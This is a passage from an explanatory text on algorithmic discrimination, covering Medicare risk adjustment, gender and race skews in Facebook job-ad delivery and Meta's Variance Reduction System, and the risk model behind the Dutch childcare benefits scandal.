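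On 25 October 2019, New York State's heads of financial services and health told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

Coots and colleagues would judge a fix to the score by what happens to patients rather than by any statistic about scores. For a care program, that would mean predicting who benefits from it. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues adopt this assumption. If a care manager cannot help some very sick patients, choosing patients by a perfect measure of illness would still give some places to the wrong people.

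### Medicare pays insurers by predicted spending

Spending is also the prediction target in a much larger system, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members have chosen a private plan under Medicare Advantage, which accounts for over $450 billion in spending a year, according to *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025).

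Medicare pays these insurers a fixed amount for each member, however much care the member uses. If the amount were the same for everybody, insurers would try to attract healthy people and avoid sick ones. A formula therefore raises or lowers the payment according to the member's age, sex and diagnoses, a process called risk adjustment. The formula's weights come from a regression on past spending on similar people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service.

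In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), the same three researchers rebuilt the formula with records of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Care for Black members cost $7,734 a year on average, and the formula predicted $691 more. The hospital software, by contrast, closely matched Black patients' lower costs. A likely reason for the difference is that the Medicare formula does not use a person's past spending, so it has less information about who tends to go without care.

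The researchers then estimated what minority members would cost if they had the same access to care as white members. They fitted a regression to white members only and used it to predict minority members' costs from their age, sex, county, disability history and number of conditions. By this standard, the prediction for black members was still $518 too low. The true shortfall may be larger, because the method relies on recorded diagnoses and would miss undiagnosed illnesses.

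Reitsma and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. The first, constrained regression, chooses the weights that give the smallest squared errors, as ordinary regression does, but considers only weights that bring each minority group's average up to its target. In practice, this raises the payment for anyone who has a condition common in those groups. The second leaves the formula alone and adds $518 to the result for every black member, with similar additions for other minority groups. To keep total spending the same, Medicare would have to take about $68 from the payment for each white member.

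Neither method made the formula noticeably worse at predicting spending. It explained 12.7% of the variation between individuals before the change and 12.6 or 12.7% afterwards. The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to set fair payments for people with several chronic illnesses.

But the money would go to insurers, who might keep it. An insurer profits when a member's care costs less than the payment, even if the cost is low because the member can't get to a doctor. Higher payments do help by making a group more attractive to enrol. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, warn that insurers design their plans to put off people for whom the formula pays too little. But insurers could enrol these people without improving their care, and Reitsma and colleagues say that Medicare would need other rules to make sure the extra money reaches patients.

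### Rural patients

Risk scores can disadvantage patients by where they live as well as by race. Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, compared about 875,000 rural and 3.3 million urban members of traditional Medicare. They used deaths to check how ill people were, because Medicare records a death whether or not the person had been seeing a doctor.

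The formula predicted too much spending for rural people. For those who also qualified for Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, it predicted $12,810, but actual spending was $11,599. Rural people's low spending was evidently not a sign of good health, because when the researchers used the same diagnoses to predict deaths, rural deaths were 17% higher than predicted and urban deaths were 4% lower.

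Replacing spending with a better label would solve only part of the problem, because the second model was trained to predict deaths and still underestimated them. Parikh and colleagues point to missing diagnoses as another possible cause, since people with few doctors nearby may have illnesses that never enter their records. Worse treatment after a diagnosis could also raise the death rate.

### The formula in 2025 and 2026

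The formula gives insurers a reason to record as many diagnoses as possible. Insurers that search old medical charts can find illnesses for which the patient has had no recent treatment. In April 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, estimated that changes in how insurers record diagnoses and similar trends would raise risk scores by 2.10% in 2026.

In January 2026, CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* proposed refitting the formula to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, instead of figures from 2018 and 2019. It also proposed to stop counting diagnoses that insurers found in charts but could not link to a particular visit.

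CMS announced its final decision on 6 April in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*. The agency adopted the rule on charts, with an exception for people who switch insurers, but dropped the refitted formula. It said insurers needed more time to adjust to the existing formula, which it had finished phasing in only that year. Payments to insurers will rise by over $13 billion in 2027, compared with about $700 million under the January proposal.

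Reitsma and colleagues estimate that meeting their targets without taking money from anyone would add less than 2% to Medicare Advantage spending, or under $9 billion a year on a total of $450 billion. Refitting the formula to newer data would not have met those targets by itself, because the formula would still have learned from spending.

Researchers are also studying whose spending should be used to estimate the formula. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026), in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*, estimated it from the private plans' own records of care, with a standard price for each service. Standard prices remove differences in what providers charge, but specialist care that a person is never able to get still adds nothing to the total.

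## Job advertising: how an auction steers who sees an advertisement

Cost distorted the health-care score because the developers used it as a label, but it affects online advertising more directly. Software spends an employer's money where it buys the most views or clicks, which can mean showing a job advertisement mostly to men even though the employer wanted to reach everyone. People who never see the advertisement are unlikely to apply, so this can skew the pool of applicants before the employer screens anyone.

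### Inside the auction

When somebody opens Facebook and there is space for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Most advertisers don't bid in each auction themselves. They choose a budget and a goal, such as views or clicks, and the platform bids on their behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to pick the winner:

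total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content. Men can get most of a job ad's views either because other advertisers outbid the employer to reach women, or because the platform predicts that men are more likely to respond.

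To see the effect of price alone, suppose an employer wants to reach 20,000 men and 20,000 women who are all equally likely to respond. The price of showing someone the advertisement depends on which other advertisers want to reach that person, and shops compete harder for the women.

| Price of a view | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 cents | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 cents | 0 | 8,000 |

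If the employer has $160, software that buys as many views as possible will show the ad to everyone who costs one cent to reach, and women will get 25% of the views. With $480, the software can also reach the people who cost two cents, and women's share rises to 37.5%. The ad reaches everyone only if the employer spends $720. An employer with $160 who required equal numbers of men and women would get about 13,300 views instead of 16,000.

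Now suppose the competition is the same for every viewer but the predicted click rates differ. An employer bids $2 a click for a forestry job ad, and the platform estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Leaving out the quality score, each showing is worth 4 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 3 cents in every auction, the forestry ad wins every auction for a male viewer and none for a female viewer. In the cooking pictures, a model that had to choose a single answer similarly turned 70% into 100%.

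### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), and found that its ad was shown to more men than women. The ad read "Information about STEM careers", with a picture representing these fields, and ran on Facebook in 191 countries, open to all adults. The website first offered up to 20 cents a click, then raised this to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad.

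Men saw the ad 2.53 million times, 28% more than the 1.98 million times women saw it. The difference was 15% among people aged 18 to 24 and 45% among those aged 35 to 44. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men who saw it, so these figures understate the gap in the number of people reached.

On average, women clicked on 0.167% of views and men on 0.131%, so lack of interest does not explain the gap. Women's use of Facebook does not explain it either, as they made up 54% of its American users and were more active than men.

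Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether the platform reached fewer women because it had learned local prejudice from earlier campaigns in countries where few employers wanted women. They compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was about the same in countries above and below the median on each measure, and in richer and poorer countries.

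This test is rather rough, because the World Bank had employment figures for only 80 of the countries and the researchers counted countries without data as not above the median. When they counted views instead of people, two differences did appear. The gap was smaller in countries where more girls went to secondary school, as one would expect if prejudice were the cause, but larger in countries where more women worked, which is the opposite.

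The evidence for price as an explanation is better. At the time, Facebook suggested how much to bid for a good chance of reaching a particular group. The suggestions averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. The difference was roughly 10 to 12 cents for women aged 25 to 44, who also missed out on the most views.

The website paid about 12 cents per click for both men and women. This is consistent with the explanation, because the website had set the same maximum for both and so would have lost the auctions in which women cost more to reach. The employer with $160 in the example also pays one cent per view for both men and women.

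Shops have a reason to pay more to show ads to women. Lambrecht and Tucker obtained data from a retailer of goods such as picture frames and coat racks. Among people who clicked on the retailer's ads, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart.

Similar campaigns on Google's ad network, Twitter and Instagram also got more views from men than from women. The gap was largest on Instagram, where women accounted for only 14% of views. Women there also clicked less often than men, so price may not have been the only cause. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive because they could not observe the auctions.

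Their result also complicates Gary Becker's argument that competition should limit discrimination in hiring. Becker reasoned that an unprejudiced firm can hire the people whom others reject, and at lower wages. In the ad auction, however, employers have to pay more to reach women, so competition makes women less likely to see the ad.

### Changing only the budget or the picture

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the effect of price in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. The same thing happens in the example with 40,000 people, where a larger budget pays for the more expensive views.

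The researchers then kept the budget and the intended audience the same and changed the ad. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the picture. When they removed the pictures, headlines and text and left only the links, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad.

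In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after the ads had been running for six and a half hours. The audiences almost reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before. This suggested that Facebook's software was choosing audiences based on the pictures themselves, not on how people reacted to them.

To check whether users' reactions caused the difference, the researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the file still contained the image. In a test open to all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects and about 45% men for the stereotypically female ones. Since users could not see any difference between the pictures, software that classifies images is by far the most likely explanation.

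This weakens one step in Lambrecht and Tucker's argument. They took women's higher click rate as evidence that predicted response was not the cause of the gap. But if Facebook predicts people's interest from the picture, it could have underestimated women's interest in a STEM ad even though the women who saw it clicked more. The budget test supports price as a cause, but wrong predictions may have added to the gap.

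Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of jobs, with five different pictures for each. All the ads had the same budget and ran at the same time for the same audience of North Carolina voters. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers selected white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred race from location.

The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white. The ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black.

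Rival bids cannot explain these differences, because every ad faced the same competition for the same people. The likely cause is the platform's predictions, which it bases on how people responded to earlier ads. This kind of bias comes from data, whereas the effect of price comes from incentives. A feedback loop may also contribute, since the platform gets few clicks from women on jobs it rarely shows them. Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe their own ads and that other lumber ads might reach different people.

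### Pairs of jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could argue that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. US law allows job advertisers to take genuine occupational qualifications into account, so a skew in who sees an ad is not necessarily unlawful. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounted for differences in qualifications by comparing ads for jobs that require the same skills at companies whose workforces differ.

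| Job | Company with more men | Company with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers |

Anyone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, so if a platform shows the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, differences in qualifications cannot be the reason. The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time for the same audience, and repeated the test with three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

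On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant skew, and the skew in the ninth was only just significant. The LinkedIn results are less certain because the researchers had to infer gender from location, and LinkedIn withheld the location for 31 to 43% of views in the audience for which they report that figure. Even so, the contrast suggests that a platform can sell job ads without a skew as large as Facebook's.

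The researchers had asked the platforms to show these ads to people likely to apply, so Facebook might say it was doing what the advertiser requested. They repeated the Facebook tests with the ads set to reach as many people as possible. The skew was smaller but still significant in seven of nine comparisons.

The experiment does not rule out the possibility that women are more interested in working for Instacart. But interest is different from qualification, and it is a poor reason to withhold a Domino's ad from a woman who would have applied, especially if the prediction about her comes from how other women behaved.

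### Facebook's reply and the 2022 settlement

When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. In another case, it invoked Section 230, a US law that broadly protects internet platforms from liability for what others publish on them, and argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call the claim about advertisers misleading, because they had asked for the same audience every time and Facebook selected who saw each ad.

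To settle several lawsuits that year, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. An employer could no longer tell Facebook to exclude women, but the auction could still exclude them. Ali and colleagues point out that broader audiences leave even more of the selection to the platform.

A 2022 settlement between Meta and the Justice Department dealt with delivery itself. It covered only housing ads, but Meta voluntarily extended its new Variance Reduction System to job and credit ads. The system first estimates the mix of people who could see an ad, weighting them by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. It then compares this mix with the people who actually see the ad:

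variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of possible views − share of actual views|

This "variance" is the share of views that would have to move between groups to reach the intended split, not the variance used in statistics. If men and women should each get half of the views but men get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce this variance. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

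Meta has to keep the variance by gender to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81% of them. An outside reviewer checks the results, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data.

Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. The gender differences were mostly small even without it.

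But the same money reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. The system made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad less to both groups, which happened in four of the six comparisons that the researchers examined by group.

The system may also be much weaker for job ads. When the researchers labelled an ad for a hair product as a housing ad, Black users accounted for 43 to 44% of the views. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, their share was 55 to 60%, not far below the 60 to 65% without the system. This evidence comes from a single ad that was not for a real job.

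Meta could also meet the settlement's targets without helping many people. The targets are based on views, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Every ad above the minimum size has the same weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a platform could leave those ads uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race.

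Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, dividing each budget equally between four campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested a related method in a real campaign that offered resources to small-business owners. The researchers found a skew in delivery. They reduced it at limited extra cost by splitting the budget between demographic groups, including a share for users whose group was unknown.

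### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads, which is roughly what US law calls disparate impact. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute said Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

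The case began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed real vacancies on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording. Ads for electricians and mechanics went mostly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation that brought the complaint, said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that Meta admitted at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, location and interests. The institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

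France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta deliver job ads without discriminating and gave it three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, NDTV reported.

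The Dutch decision is an opinion and the French one a recommendation, so neither has the force of a court judgment. But both bodies held the platform responsible for a skew that the advertisers had not asked for.

The problem extends beyond job ads. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) found that, during the 2024 European elections, Facebook and Instagram were more likely to show populist parties' ads to men than to women, even after accounting for content, targeting and competition from other advertisers.

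### Who is responsible for other people's bids?

If an ad for a lumber job reaches few women because the platform predicts they will not want the job, the platform's prediction clearly caused the skew. Responsibility is harder to assign when women miss a job ad because shops outbid the employer. The shops want to sell coat racks and may not know that the employer exists. The employer asked for the ad to be shown to everyone, and the platform used the same rule in every auction.

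The shops seem the least responsible, because they cannot know which ads theirs displace. Employers have somewhat more control, since they choose the budget and the goal, and a larger budget can reach more women. But in Lambrecht and Tucker's study, Facebook showed advertisers only an average suggested bid for the whole audience, so an employer would have had to look up the price for each group to learn that showing ads to women cost more.

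Even an employer who knew this might have been unable to correct it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so they could pay more to show the ad to women. Facebook rejected the ads because its rules prohibit job ads that exclude either gender. This is the same conflict as in the loan example, where the lender could equalise outcomes only by treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity.

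The law is unsettled. A legal analysis cited in Imana and colleagues' 2021 audit suggests that Section 230 may protect a platform that carries out an advertiser's request, but perhaps not one whose own algorithm creates the skew. A skew caused by rival bids fits neither case well, because the advertiser did not request it and the platform's algorithm produced it only in combination with other companies' bids.

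The platform has the strongest responsibility to correct the skew because it sees all the bids and sets the rule that combines them. Meta's system shows that a correction can work whatever the cause of the skew. It compares an ad's viewers with the people who could have seen it, so it counteracts the effects of rival bids as well as those of the platform's own predictions. The Dutch institute's demand that Meta monitor and adjust its algorithm also makes sense whatever the cause. Publishing the code would not be enough because, as Lambrecht and Tucker note, a reader would find only an ordinary attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

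In the example with $160, equal delivery reduces the employer's views by a sixth. Meta currently passes the cost of its system on to advertisers, and if job ads become too expensive, some employers may advertise less. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how the auction sets prices for these ads, so that Meta bears part of the cost of the correction.

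## The Dutch childcare benefits system: all three routes at once

In the Dutch childcare benefits system, people lost out when software selected them for checks, rather than when it passed them over, as in job advertising. The officials who then checked their applications could reclaim everything they had received.

### A benefit paid in advance

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for families with high incomes to as much as 96% for those with low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits office, then part of the tax office, paid the benefit in advance, calculated the final amount afterwards and reclaimed any excess.

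Low-income families therefore received the most and had the most to repay if the office rejected their claim. Suppose a single mother has childcare costs of €20,000 a year and the benefit covers 90%. She should pay €2,000 herself but pays only €1,900. A proportionate response would be to recalculate the benefit as 90% of the €19,900 the provider received and reclaim the €90 difference. But until October 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that it could treat her whole claim as invalid and demand all €18,000 back. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect.

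Parents whom officials labelled fraudsters fared even worse. If they owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused them a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Some families lost their homes, and some broke up.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented. Nobody knew exactly how many families the office had harmed, but by June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The government also arranged payments for about 70,000 children. Poor cooperation between authorities, changing political demands and complicated procedures slowed the payments, and Amnesty expected some parents to wait years.

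### From application to risk score

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a finance ministry letter to parliament, describes how it worked. Each month, before the office paid anyone, the model gave every application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

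The model used several dozen features, which the office called indicators. They included income, debts to the benefits office, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. Staff chose the indicators, and the model learned from past applications how much weight to give each one and what thresholds to use. For example, it might set a threshold at 10 kilometres if errors were more common when the childcare was farther away than that. A small personal contribution to the childcare costs often raised the score sharply, because staff had found more errors among parents who paid little. Those parents mostly have low incomes, so this indicator was also a proxy for poverty.

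A high score delayed payment. New applicants waited a month or more, sometimes several months, while parents who already received the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. The officials who checked the applications knew neither the score nor the reason for it. This should have kept the score from influencing their judgment, but it also left them unable to tell parents why the office had picked them. More than two thirds of the checks ended with a lower benefit, and almost 6,000 with a higher one.

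### Who got checked

The Ministry of Finance's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in April 2022, counted about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019. About 26,000 of these checks concerned childcare, or roughly 360 a month. The data protection authority had earlier put the number at 100 a month. The table compares everyone who received the childcare benefit with the applicants whom staff checked.

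| | Checked after selection by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |

These shares imply that applicants without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be checked as those with it, and applicants without a partner about 20 times as likely as those with one. The ministry could not isolate the effect of any single indicator, because the model weighed them in combination and changed the weights over time. It attributed part of the pattern to the benefit itself, which pays the most to people with low incomes. The model mainly selected poor single parents, Dutch as well as foreign, though foreigners were heavily overrepresented among them.

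### The pressure to recover money

Dutch politicians had worried about benefit fraud since the 1980s, and from 2011 the government took an increasingly hard line on childcare benefits. The tax office had to prove its new data-driven methods were efficient by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the methods' cost. Amnesty International calls this a "perverse incentive" to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

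If a check costs the office €500, reclaiming €90 from the single mother loses it €410, while reclaiming €18,000 under the strict reading of the law pays for 36 checks. An office that has to cover its costs will therefore find it hard to give up that reading, even if nobody in it wants to harm her.

The model was trained to predict whether an application was correct, not how much money a check would bring in, so the incentive did not determine what it predicted. The Ministerie van Financiën describes the aim as catching errors early, so that parents would not run up large debts. But it also admits that the office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield, and paid too little attention to the output as a whole. Staff did not properly examine which people the model picked until late 2019, when an advisory committee asked.

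### Dutch or not Dutch

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. The ministry says the indicator was included because a scandal known as the "Bulgarian fraud" was in the news while staff were building the model, and because staff had the impression that people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications.

The second reason might have been true, since official forms are harder in a foreign language. But nationality was a poor way to measure the problem. A Swedish nurse registered as a resident of Utrecht is as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch one, yet the model would have rated her a higher risk. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggested an indicator based on the actual rules, which would record whether the applicant is Dutch, is an EU citizen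 registered with a Dutch municipality, or has a valid residence permit.

The government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this argument, because a person's score depended partly on whether they held a Dutch passport. The model did treat all foreign nationalities alike and count dual nationals with a Dutch passport as Dutch, and a foreign passport alone was never enough for selection. These facts limit the indicator's effect but do not justify it. The office also had an early warning from the deputy national ombudsman, who questioned the indicator in 2013 and concluded that such rules could discriminate in practice, even if that was not their purpose.

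Another indicator measured how long ago the applicant's citizen service number, which everyone registered in the Netherlands has, became active. According to the office's documentation, it was meant to show how long somebody had been in the country. The median was 2 years among the childcare applicants whom staff checked and 28 years among all recipients. Age explains some of this gap, since the people selected were on average five years younger. Even so, the indicator had a discriminatory effect, according to a research report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024). The ministry did not draw parliament's attention to the indicator until *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022).

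The office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. In one month of 2019, 21% of the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores still lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of everyone else. The share among people checked over the whole period was also 21%. The model evidently still picked out many of the same people through its remaining indicators, as the loan model did through district.

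### Past errors as training data

The model learned from thousands of applications that staff had checked by hand and marked correct or incorrect. Checking one group more often fills such records with that group's errors. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. If officials are suspicious of foreigners and check four times as many non-Dutch applications as Dutch ones, they will record about four times as many errors by non-Dutch parents.

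| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Applications checked | 100 | 400 |
| Errors recorded | 10 | 40 |
| Errors per application | 1% | 4% |
| Errors per check | 10% | 10% |

Non-Dutch applicants now account for 40 of the 50 errors on file. An official who looks at the file will think that they make most of the mistakes. If developers train a model on these 50 errors and 50 correct applications drawn equally from both groups, 10 of the 35 Dutch examples (29%) and 40 of the 65 non-Dutch ones (62%) will be errors.

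But if a model is trained only on checked applications, including the correct ones, the error rate in its training data is 10% for both groups. Only the checked applications have labels, just as police searches produce labels only for the people searched. This does not distort the comparison between the groups, because the officials in the example picked which applications to check at random within each group.

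According to a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, the developers trained the first version of the Dutch model partly on cases from the forerunner of the tax office's fraud blacklist, using them as examples of risk. Depending on who was on that list, these cases could have introduced the distortion just described. Later versions learned from the results of the model's own selections, which included both correct and incorrect applications, and from some applications that staff had picked at random.

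Amnesty International and the ministry disagree about whether the bias grew. Amnesty's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the self-learning model reproduced the flaws of its design. The ministry reports that the nationality indicator instead lost its predictive value as staff checked more foreigners and found many of their applications correct, and that the office eventually dropped it for that reason. This is plausible for a model that learns from the results of checks, but it is hard to verify because the ministry did not publish the weights month by month.

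### Where a loop could still form

The model learned from the results of officials' checks, which were often wrong. If parents failed to send a document, or if the office lost or misfiled one, the official could mark a correct application as incorrect, and the model then learned from that mark.

More thorough checks produce more of these false errors. Officials decided case by case whether to ask for a few documents or for complete proof covering a longer period. If each document has a 2% chance of going missing, a parent who has to send one has a 2% chance of failing the check, and a parent who has to send ten has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even if both applications are perfect. Any group that officials investigate more thoroughly will look less reliable, even when errors are counted per check. This is label bias, and more examples would not have removed it.

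Debt created another loop. A family that had to repay €18,000 and couldn't was left in debt to the benefits office, and such debts were among the indicators. The people selected for childcare checks owed an average of €5,588, compared with €599 for all recipients. A harsh decision could therefore make another check more likely, and in each check the office might find a missing signature.

The three routes strengthened one another. Political alarm over fraud encouraged the designers to include nationality in the model. The need to recover money favoured a strict reading of the rules, so trivial mistakes made applications "incorrect", and the model was trained on those labels. The labels gave statistical support to the staff's suspicions, and the resulting repayments made the methods look worth their cost.

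### The regulator's findings

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million in November 2021 for three violations. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains each one in its decision:

- The benefits office kept records of Dutch people's other nationalities although it had no use for them, since a Dutch passport already satisfied the nationality condition. In May 2018 its system still listed dual nationality for 1.4 million people. The authority judged this unlawful and imposed a fine of €750,000.
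- The office used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, from at least March 2016 to October 2018. This was unlawful and also discriminatory, and the fine was €1 million.
- Staff used nationality when looking for organised fraud, again unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, which brought another €1 million fine. In 2014 they retrieved data on all 6,074 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013. According to Amnesty, the alert behind this search concerned only 120 to 150 people.

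The authority judged whether the last two practices were discriminatory by asking whether the office had treated comparable people differently, to their disadvantage, and without a reasonable and objective justification. The office said its experience justified the practices, but its own searches did not support the idea that nationality helped to detect organised fraud.

The authority also took account of false statements. In July 2017 the head of the tax office told it that the benefits office held no data on Dutch applicants' other nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. A senior official corrected this only in April 2019. The ministry accepted the fine and apologised.

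In April 2022 the authority imposed a separate fine of €3.7 million on the tax office for its fraud blacklist, Associated Press (2022) reported. The blacklist, a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), held the names of 270,000 people, many of whom officials had wrongly labelled as fraudsters. An internal investigation found that staff had instructions to use people's nationality and appearance to judge whether they might be a fraud risk.

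The blacklist and the risk model were not automatically connected, and a high score did not by itself put anyone on the list, but the two did share some data. Apart from the cases used to train the first version, about half the people whom the benefits office had registered in the FSV also went on a "supervision list". The Ministerie van Financiën could not explain why only some did. For a long time afterwards, staff checked every application or change these people submitted, and the results became training data for the model.

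### The model or the rules?

The recovery rules probably caused more of the financial damage than the risk model did, though the model gets much of the attention in accounts of the scandal. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

The number of checks supports this. Even if each of the 26,000 childcare checks had ruined a different family, they could not account for all of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by mid-2021. The comparison is rough, because the count of checks leaves out 2013 and not everyone who came forward had necessarily suffered harm. But the office also found parents in other ways. For example, when it investigated a childcare organisation, it could then check all the parents who used it.

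The ministry first told parliament that these group investigations did not use the model. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën corrected this. A team that helped start such investigations had received the risk scores, and the office had also used the scores to select addresses for joint inspections and in cases about terrorist financing. The model's influence was therefore wider than the number of checks suggests, although nobody has established how often a score changed what happened to a family.

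If the office had kept the model but made its rules proportionate, the single mother would have waited longer for her money and repaid €90. Foreign applicants would still have faced more checks and delays, which is discrimination, but few families would have gone bankrupt. If the office had instead kept the rules but chosen whom to check at random, it would still have demanded €18,000 from any parent who had underpaid by €100. The burden would have fallen less heavily on poor single parents and foreigners, but the affected families could still have gone bankrupt.

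So the rules mostly determined how much an error cost, and the model helped determine which parents had to pay. Officials were partly responsible for both. They lost documents, refused to tell parents what was missing, and assumed gross negligence because a debt was large. Some officials also selected people by nationality without using a model, as the searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians show, and removing the software would not have stopped them.

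This does not make the model a minor matter. The harshest rules do the most damage when an office applies them to people who have no savings and cannot afford a lawyer, and the model was very good at finding such people. The same scores could have directed help to them. In its response to the fine, another *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the ministry described a planned successor along those lines. It would not learn its thresholds from past correct and incorrect applications, and officials would know which possible error to look for and could explain it to the applicant. The office tried it on 500 applications for rent benefit in 2021. (Amsterdam later attempted to build a fair model for checking welfare applications that did learn from past cases.)

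### Other selection tools at the tax office

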